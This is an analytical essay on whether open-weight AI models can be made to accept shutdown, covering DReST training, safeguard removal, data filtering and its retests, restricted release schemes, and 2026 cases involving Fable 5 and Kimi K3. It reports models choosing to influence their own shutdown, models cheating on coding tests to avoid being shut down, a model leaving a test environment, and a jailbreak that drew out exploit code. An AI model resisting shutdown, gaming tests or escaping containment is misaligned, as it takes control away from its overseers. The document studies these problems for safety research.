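Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward scheme, DReST, that trains agents towards this condition. An agent goes through the same small environment many times, with no memory of earlier rounds. In round i, a coin of value c earns it

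reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of the length it chose, so the best short trajectory earns as much as the best long one. In the other factor, which discourages repetition, λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. In the third round, the best long trajectory earns 0.9¹ = 0.9, while the best short one earns 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. Because the agent can't remember its choices, it can't deliberately alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as that length allows.

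Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. A later account of the same work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, gives results for two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. After training, the average probability of choosing the longer trajectory fell from 0.995 to 0.487 for Qwen and from 0.789 to 0.502 for Llama. Both models still almost always chose the best option of a given length.

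In a second test, the models could give up some of their score to influence when shutdown came. Suppose a short run scores 2, a long run scores 10 and each is equally likely, for an average of 6. By giving up 1 point, the agent can make the long run 90 per cent likely. Its average then rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, although it scores less than before at either length. An agent that maximises its average score would make this trade, but one that is neutral about shutdown would not.

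On 500 prompts with this structure, training reduced the average probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to under 1 per cent. The training prompts had contained no gambles of this kind, so the models had generalised to some extent. However, a fully neutral agent would have a probability of zero, and Llama also overshot, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even where doing so raised its score at every length. These are small models answering questions about imagined choices. In an earlier experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, which made the overseer explicit, training cut the rate at which the model chose to influence the human from 91 to 47 per cent.

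Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In a small grid with a button that gives more time and more coins, an ordinary agent always presses the button, while a neutral one presses it half the time, however many coins it gives up. The usefulness score in these experiments doesn't count this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best result for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness. They rely on Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful in that everyday sense, but *Towards shutdownable agents* leaves testing this to future experiments.

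A developer could add this training before releasing a model, but it might not last. In a comment published with *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal argues that an agent that copies itself passes on its neutrality, and that making a capable copy without that neutrality would be hard because the agent would need to set up a training process. A person with the weights can openly set up such a process. Cullen and colleagues didn't develop Qwen or Llama, but they could change how these models respond to shutdown because the weights were public, and somebody else could presumably change it back.

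### How easily people remove trained safeguards

Most of the evidence on removing safeguards concerns a model's training to refuse harmful requests, rather than its acceptance of shutdown. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose refusals people had removed with one recent technique, compared with about 600 in 2024. Removal can take a few minutes, and the head of an AI security firm told the broadcaster that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do what once took a senior specialist.

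The count covers only public uploads made with one technique, so it leaves out private copies and gives little information about how the models are used. Several uploads may be variants of the same original. Michigan Public mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of attacks as uses, along with anecdotes of extremists and fraudsters looking for help.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites work from before 2025 in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. That model is now dated, but the newer figures suggest that removal has since become easier. The same review cites evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so an operator may weaken them by accident. It concludes that a safety evaluation of a released model is weak evidence of how safe its derivatives are. Shutdown rates measured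 on the original model are likewise weak evidence of whether its derivatives will accept shutdown.

None of this shows directly that people are removing shutdown deference. Safety refusals and shutdown deference may be connected, since the 30-billion Qwen3 Instruct model refused on safety grounds in about 20 per cent of its answers under the oversight suffix. If all those refusals became convergent answers, the model's rate of convergent answers would rise from about 3 to about 23 per cent, though nobody has tested this. Operators who find refusals annoying have an obvious motive to remove them. Hardly any operator wants a copy that ignores their own request to stop, but one that ignores such requests from everyone else could be quite attractive.

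### The steerability dilemma

Hoscilowicz defines a model's steerability as how effectively people can change its behaviour, and distinguishes two kinds. Authorised steerability is how well builders and users can get the behaviour they intend, such as stopping on request. Unauthorised steerability is how well attackers can get behaviour that the builders have ruled out. Safety requires high authorised steerability, and security requires very low unauthorised steerability. Hoscilowicz argues that, at present, if a builder can easily steer an open-weight model, a malicious holder can steer it just as easily. If such models became extremely capable and stayed this steerable, the main danger might be large-scale misuse by people, with uncontrollable AI a lesser one.

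Hoscilowicz's experiment illustrates the problem, since two similar suffixes pushed the same models in opposite directions, but it can't show that the two kinds of steerability must always go together. A company that hosts its model can partly separate them, although customers can still misuse the model through clever prompts. He describes withholding the weights as the only widely used way to separate them. The alternatives he lists, which would make released models harder to alter, are still research ideas or work only moderately well.

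An instruction or a round of fine-tuning has the same effect on an open-weight model whether or not the person supplying it has authority over the model. The signature check in *ShutdownMod* is meant to address this by letting a model verify whether a request comes from the holder of a particular key. However, the key appears in the model's instructions, so anyone who runs a private copy can write instructions that name themselves as the trusted operator.

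The dilemma is milder for shutdown than for refusals, because a criminal gains no harmful ability from a model that stops when he tells it to. However, he can instruct or retrain it to ignore anyone else who wants it to stop. Making a model resist all further changes would have a drawback too, since an honest operator who discovered a fault would struggle to correct it.

### To whom a copy should defer

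The simplest rule is for a downloaded model to accept shutdown from its current operator. Downloaded models already come fairly close to this. When a signature check was available, even the least compliant model in the *ShutdownMod* trials followed genuine requests more than 88 per cent of the time in each setting, and most models complied far more often. This rule requires nothing from the developer after release, but it offers no protection when the operator is causing the harm or has lost track of the instance.

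If a downloaded copy deferred to the developer, the developer could stop it in some of those cases. The stop notices would have to reach the copy, though, and the operator can block them. Signing the notices with the developer's key would prevent forgery, but in Biyani and colleagues' set-up, a separate program checked the notices and passed the result to the model. On a private machine, the operator controls that program and can remove it or make it report every notice as fake. Honest operators who chose open weights to avoid being cut off would also object to the developer having this power, and a thief who obtained the developer's key could halt every copy that still obeyed notices signed with it.

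A third possibility is that the copy should work for no one once the chain of authority is broken. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, offers a basis for this. It asks Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on AI, for example by telling it to stop an action. It also says that accepting oversight does not mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic, or doing whatever individual users say. A thief who runs stolen weights would not seem to be appropriately sanctioned, so on this wording Claude would not have to defer to him as an overseer.

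A developer could train a model to stop helping when it has strong evidence that its weights were stolen, while still allowing anyone, including the thief, to shut it down. That would be safer than a model that fought back on its own judgement, which might be wrong. However, the model would have to infer the theft from its surroundings, which the thief controls, and the thief could try to retrain the rule away. And if text hidden in a file can make an agent stop work, a forged message about stolen weights might make a legitimately hosted model stop serving its customers.

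Deliberate release differs from theft because the developer has given its permission. If a stolen model refuses to work for the thief, no legitimate user is harmed. When a company publishes weights for anyone to download, the people who run them are the intended users, and there is no unauthorized transfer for the model to detect. Some will violate the licence, but a copy can't reliably tell them from the rest because it has only the information its operator gives it. A model trained to go passive whenever it was outside its developer's control would refuse to work for everyone the release was meant to serve.

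## Safeguards built into the weights: the Deep Ignorance experiment

If nobody can reach a downloaded copy, a safeguard has to be in the weights before release and survive whatever the holder does next. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much further training or editing it can survive. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to achieve tamper resistance by leaving a subject out of a model's training data. Safety training usually teaches a model not to use knowledge it still has, so a little more training can make the model use it again. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach the model that subject.

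### What the filter removed

The Deep Ignorance experiment focused on biology relevant to biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

The filter had two stages. In the first, a language model listed technical terms from a collection of research papers on the subject, and a program searched every training document for them. More than 90 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents sorted the rest into those about the unwanted subject and those that only shared its vocabulary. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter needed less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

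O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the data for one model. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document the word search had flagged, without using the classifier. This was about 8 per cent of documents in the main training phase and 9 per cent in a shorter final phase. For the "weak filter" model, they used the classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that were harmless, so they removed only 5 per cent in that phase.

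| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, questions that are hard to guess | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer rated separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

A model can score 46 per cent on the full WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores about 25 per cent on both the reduced set and this version.

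The strong filter brought the second score down to chance. On the first, both filtered models stayed about ten points above chance, perhaps because some of those questions can still be guessed. General ability hardly changed. The model trained with the weak filter had a higher average, but almost all of the gain came from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

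### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied a leading safeguard called circuit breaking to the finished unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains a model so that text on the unwanted subject scrambles its internal activity, while its processing of other text stays the same. In a second version, they also disturbed the model's internal activity to provoke bad answers and trained it not to give them. Before any tampering, both versions suppressed the unwanted knowledge about as well as filtering did.

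The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the research papers that accompany WMDP-Bio. Each attack ran for about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and 305 million tokens, and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of circuit breaking.

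Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also soon undid circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the unwanted subject. Filtering was therefore harder to undo by accident.

Ten thousand steps is not much work for someone who already has the hardware and the data. O'Brien and colleagues concede this, but they expect good data to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That sum includes the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. Casper and colleagues leave open whether collecting data is a real obstacle, and note that the tampering itself may cost only tens of dollars. A filter like this probably protects best against people who couldn't collect the filtered-out material themselves.

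### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information it reads. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. An operator could get a similar effect by connecting a filtered model to a search tool.

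Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject even when the prompt contains the answer. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted these questions, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts.

How serious this is depends on how much the model adds to the search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool can use it without a model. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge might also be worse at finding the right material, as human beginners are, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

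O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the filtered models false information in place of what had been removed. They had a language model rewrite the papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and added the results to the final training phase. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and the filtered models' scores on the unwanted subject often rose. They suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models guess the answers.

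### How later tests changed the claims

Safeguards added after training have a poor record. Unlearning methods try to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. In one kind of tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. Papers on such defences often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attacked these defences, the best lasted several hundred fine-tuning steps and many lasted only dozens. The defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

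A difference in units may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 passages per step, so 500 steps is 8,000 examples. But in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

Filtering has also looked less secure since 2025. Casper and colleagues mention that one implementation was ineffective for gpt-oss. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge filtering most directly in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They took the published Deep Ignorance models and rewrote some of the weights in a way that leaves a model's answers unchanged but alters how quickly further training takes effect. They then fine-tuned each model for 293 steps.

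| Model after 293 steps | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rewritten first | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The rewriting took little compute and needed no extra data, yet it eliminated the filter's advantage on the training questions. Rewriting the unfiltered model in a similar way made it learn more slowly than the original filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account.

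That conclusion seems a little too strong. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. This gap is uncertain, since each model had only three runs and the results varied by several points. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. The retest does show that the measured resistance depends heavily on how the attacker begins. Rosati and colleagues also prove that a model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it in a single step. Their example is artificial, but it shows that ignorance at release does not by itself guarantee slow relearning.

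Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with a second safeguard. They chose medicine as a harmless test topic, removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content, and trained models of up to about a billion weights. Every 50 training steps, they adjusted the weights once to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Then they counted how many tokens of medical text they had to train each model on before it matched an unfiltered one.

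In the largest model, filtering alone withstood 0.10 million tokens of an attacker's training, filtering followed by unlearning withstood 0.15 million, and the new method withstood 2.09 million. The new method withstood about 3 times as many tokens as filtering in the smallest model and 20 times as many in the largest, with little loss of general ability. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's training text. Glarou and Jaggi used the most effective learning rate and schedule for each attack, but Rosati and colleagues' result suggests that attackers can vary more than these two settings.

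In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, safeguards researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute give their best-guess ratings of the available techniques. They consider curating the training data and audits that give testers full access to the model especially important. They note that a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes. The institute took part in the Deep Ignorance study and made these judgements before the retest, so its preference for filtering may need revising.

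Developers report little work of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models from 2025. The developers of six models mentioned curating data for safety, and the developer of one, gpt-oss, reported tests of tampering. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, though developers may do more than they publish.

### Why filtering cannot supply deference

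To defeat a filter, an attacker has to give the model facts it lacks. Removing shutdown deference requires no new facts. A model that can work on a task already knows how to keep working, so the attacker only has to change how the model responds when someone asks it to stop.

A developer who filters descriptions of machines resisting shutdown out of the training data, so that the model never learns the idea, may not get a lasting safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, from propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. When they tested another team's models, whose training data had been filtered for harmful content, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They hypothesize that filtering can durably remove knowledge but not propensities.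 They didn't test resistance to shutdown, but it looks more like a propensity. Even without those descriptions, a capable agent could work out that it can't finish a task after someone switches it off.

Too much filtering might even make deference worse. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem in terms of how an agent should respond to shutdown requests in specified circumstances, whether or not there is a button. To comply, an agent has to recognise both the request and the circumstances in which it applies, and a model that had never read about shutdown could be worse at this.

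Filtering could still limit what a disobedient copy can do. A copy trained on little material about breaking into computers would be less able to move to another machine before its operator stops it. However, Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, and a copy with a search tool could look up some of the missing information.

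No published work appears to have made shutdown deference itself resistant to tampering. Hudson developed a closely related method, which rewrites an agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates. He tested it in small simulated grids and on language models that had to write code to pass a series of tests. The language models cheated about 90 per cent of the time and were almost always caught. When their instructions gave them the rewritten goal, they no longer tried to avoid being shut down for cheating. But the goal was in the prompt, so an operator could delete it.

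In a proper test, researchers would take a model that reliably accepts shutdown, fine-tune it in many different ways, and count the training steps until it starts ignoring shutdown requests. Some of the fine-tuning should use harmless data, because an operator might weaken a copy's deference by accident, much as fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking. A successful safeguard would also have to leave the rest of the model open to correction.

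### Releases that keep something back

Under some proposals, people who download a model don't get everything it needs. Whoever controls the missing part can stop a copy by withholding that part, but only if the copy can't run without it. Such a model is not open-weight in the ordinary sense, because its users can't run it independently.

The mildest version locks certain abilities. In earlier experiments, developers trained models to reveal some of their knowledge only when the prompt contained a password. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes a single set of published weights with a public configuration for everyone and a private one that a secret key unlocks. The public configuration is open-weight, and only its operator can stop it. The developer can withhold the key, but taking it back from someone who has saved it would be much harder. The published file also contains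 the locked abilities, and O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few examples brought out hidden abilities.

A stronger version keeps some of the weights inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes AdaLoc, a system in which a small set of weights serves as the key. The hardware protects those weights while the model runs, and anyone who copies the rest gets a model of little use. The method has not yet been scaled up to large language models. A developer could stop a copy if the hardware needed regularly renewed permission to run it, but if the key were delivered permanently, the operator would decide whether to keep running the copy. This approach protects a single model, whereas some proposals for chips would have the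 processor enforce a licence on everything it runs.

Casper and colleagues discuss three related schemes. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure machines. In a split deployment, the user runs part of the model and the developer runs the rest, so the developer can stop every copy by shutting down its server. However, exchanging messages between the two parts slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the developer's part if it is small. With homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data, the developer could publish an encrypted model for which only the developer can encrypt inputs. It could then stop all use by refusing to encrypt more inputs. Existing homomorphic encryption systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

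Other formats are meant to let people run a model but not retrain it. *SOPHON* (2024) reports that fine-tuning its protected models for restricted tasks took about as much effort as training from scratch, or more. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) seeks a compromise between hosting a model and publishing its weights. As *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) explains, the developer replaces some of the weights with terms of a mathematical series, which are meant to give the same answers while hiding the original weights. The terms also let the developer make the model run more slowly.

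*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) concentrates a model's learning in a secret subset of its weights. The developer publishes all the weights but not the list of which ones matter. Fine-tuning without the list disturbs the other weights and makes the fine-tuned model worse, while the original model keeps working well. If this held up, it could preserve any disposition the model had at release, including shutdown deference, which makes it more relevant here than filtering. But it relies on how the weights respond to training, and Rosati and colleagues changed that response without affecting a model's answers. An operator could also override the disposition with a prompt.

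These formats don't give anyone a new way to stop a copy. The models are still open-weight in the sense that anyone can download and run them, but users lose the freedom to adapt them, which is one of the main reasons for choosing open weights.

An expiry date would let a developer limit how long a model stays in use. None of the release methods that Casper and colleagues review includes one, and it is hard to see how weights alone could enforce it, since they contain no clock. If the surrounding software checks the date, the operator can remove the check or set the clock back. A model trained to stop after a certain day would still have to get the date from its operator. An expiry date would work only if the copy needed something renewed from outside, such as a key that protected hardware accepts for one month at a time. Whoever issues the keys could then stop the copy by not renewing them,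 but the model would no longer be open-weight in the ordinary sense.

| Release method | Who could stop a copy, apart from its operator | Open-weight in the ordinary sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Key for certain abilities | Nobody; the developer can only withhold the key | Yes, for the public configuration |
| Some weights in protected hardware | Whoever renews the hardware's permission, if it needs renewal | No |
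| Split between user and developer | The developer | No |
| Encrypted model | The developer | No |
| Can be run but not retrained | Nobody | Partly; people can run it but not adapt it |
| Expiry date checked by ordinary software | Nobody, once the operator removes the check | Yes |
| Expiry date enforced by renewable keys | Whoever issues the keys | No |

Casper and colleagues see split, hardware-locked and encrypted releases as possible steps toward full publication, though hardware locking and encryption may suit only niche uses.

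## June and July 2026: one model switched off, another released for download

In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its newest models offline worldwide within hours. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, and US officials began debating what they could still do about it.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block harmful-looking requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

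Anthropic received the letter three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter ordered the company to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

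Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with a prompting technique, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out two conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find.

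The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which it issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Rozenshtein describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

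It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights never leave the servers. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American software over the internet, and that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to such use. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, so the shutdown went ahead without this question being settled.

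Anthropic's other models stayed available, and many customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, though the switch was not always smooth. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that businesses whose software called Fable 5 automatically might face interruptions even if all their staff were American. A writer at the technology site ServeTheHome lost a software project's workflow, which Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had handled much less accurately. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring foreign employees could also keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

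On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed the lifting. Both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, although Mythos 5 was still limited to selected partners. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which by its own account blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

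The government needed only one company's cooperation to switch the model off, and no preparation beyond keeping the weights private. The order had less effect on the ability that had caused the alarm. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Kimi K2.7, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration. The order could not affect copies of Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and the finding concerns one technique rather than everything Fable 5 can do.

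### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July through its own service and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. For eleven days, K3 was a hosted model, and Moonshot could still have decided not to publish the weights.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used that time to test it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, placed K3 well below the leading American models. On 41 tasks that required exploiting known flaws in Chrome's software, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the leading models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its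 safeguards did not prevent the attempts. In August the US firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had left a test environment built with the UK institute's free software. The institute told Insurance Journal (2026) that it had not been involved and that the problem was how the firm had configured the tool.

Moonshot published the weights on Monday 27 July, as promised. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes K3 as the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes, about 24 times the size of gpt-oss-120b, but it fits on a single large disk. The same day, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) counted seven companies already selling access to K3 through the service OpenRouter. Feng reports that Alibaba's cloud business and a computing platform using Huawei's chips could also run it, so K3 did not depend on American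 hardware.

The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page gives anyone free permission to use, modify, redistribute and sell the model, with two main conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to language models and has revenue above $20 million over any twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use.

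### What US officials considered

US officials considered acting against Chinese open-weight models in 2025, well before K3, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). They discussed adding several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. They also considered a security advisory, supply-chain rules, and an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation blocked all of these measures, but K3 revived interest in them.

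On 22 July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable, meaning that it trained K3 on Fable's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the prospect of sanctions and Entity List designations for such copying, as Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). If the accusation is right, K3 acquired some of Fable's abilities, but the government could not switch it off as it could Fable. But any copying must have been quick, because Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days when K3 appeared.

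A spokesperson for the Commerce Department's export bureau also confirmed that it was investigating whether firms like Moonshot were getting advanced American chips, according to The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong*. The threatened tool, the Entity List, had meanwhile fallen out of use. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no additions since October 2025.

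In early August the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which companies submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after release. Policy on Chinese models was still undecided on 5 August.

### What anyone could still do about K3

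Suppose that someone had discovered a serious danger in K3 after 27 July. Several measures would still have been possible, each affecting different copies.

| Measure | Who would have to act | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites | The site, usually after a request or order | Future downloads from that site | Existing copies, other sites, direct sharing |
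| Ending the licence | Moonshot, then a court | Users whom Moonshot can find and sue | Everyone else |
| Limits on cloud companies | A government and the companies | Instances on those companies' machines | Private machines, clouds abroad |
| Bans on use | A government and the users who obey it | Organisations that comply or face inspection | Secret users, users abroad |
| Voluntary update | Moonshot and each operator | Copies whose operators replace them | Copies whose operators keep the old version |

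Meta tried takedowns in 2023, after the weights of its language model LLaMA leaked. It had given them only to researchers it approved case by case, but someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop found the model easily available through several torrents, which let people download a file from one another's computers without a central host. Vice quoted a notice from Meta that described one user's upload as an unauthorised distribution, and reported that the user's repository had gone offline. After receiving Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), GitHub acted against a network of 403 repositories, consisting of an original and other users' copies of it.

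Takedowns worked where there was a company to ask, which torrents don't have. One notice was enough for 403 repositories because GitHub tracks which copies come from which original. The takedowns may also have led some people to give up looking for a copy, but these reports don't establish how many.

Deleting a released model quickly may not help much. In 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again.

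Takedowns of K3 would have a weaker legal basis than those of LLaMA. Meta could complain of infringement because it had never allowed the public to distribute LLaMA, but K3's licence allows public distribution. Moonshot could delete its own page, but would have little ground for demanding that others delete theirs. However, K3's 1.56-terabyte file is awkward to download and share, so removing it from the main sites might deter more casual users than the LLaMA takedowns did.

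Moonshot would also struggle to end the licence, because it contains no clause for doing so. Some open-weight licences do, such as that of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, under which users lose their rights if they sue the company for infringement over the model. But ending a licence only makes further use unlawful. The model keeps working, and the developer still has to find the users and take them to court. Moonshot's main leverage is over large cloud companies that sell access to K3, because they need a separate agreement, which it can refuse.

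That requirement also makes those companies easier for the US government to regulate. With earlier Kimi models, an American cloud company could download the weights and sell access without dealing with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited in the newsletter Interconnected, thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit this, because a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A company that signs a contract with Moonshot is clearly doing business with it, so the government could use sanctions or the Commerce Department's power to block transactions with firms from "foreign adversary" countries.

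*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) likewise argues that the available legal tools work best against transactions and services. An Entity List designation would restrict what American firms could supply to Moonshot but would not stop an American from downloading K3.

Limits on cloud companies would probably affect most people who use K3, since few can afford the machines to run it, but not a business with its own hardware or a cloud company in China. A customer could also rent ordinary machines and install K3 on them. Moonshot's clause is about selling access to a model, so it might not cover the company renting out the machines, which may not know what its customer is running.

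A ban on use could in principle cover private machines too. It would work best on organisations that generally obey the law and can be inspected, such as government departments and their contractors. Even these might have trouble complying, because products can contain derivatives of a banned model under other names. PBS reports that Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing its latest product on a Moonshot model. A customer who had promised to avoid Moonshot's models could easily have missed that.

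MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks that bans would achieve more than critics expect. He argues that malicious users would have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud company's servers, and US law can reach both. He also thinks a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary businesses would avoid it. He accepts that American law cannot easily reach hosts and users abroad, and hopes that cooperation with China would help. The LLaMA torrents count against his claim about where users would get the weights. His claim about where they would run them is more convincing for a model as large as K3, though it would weaken as hardware became cheaper or people made smaller derivatives.

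Finally, Moonshot could publish a safer version and hope that people adopt it. Later in 2026, Ding and Anderson reported that the company had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Most businesses don't need those abilities, but anyone using K3 to attack computers has good reason to keep the old version. Alibaba instead withheld the full weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, so it kept the controls that Moonshot had given up with K3.

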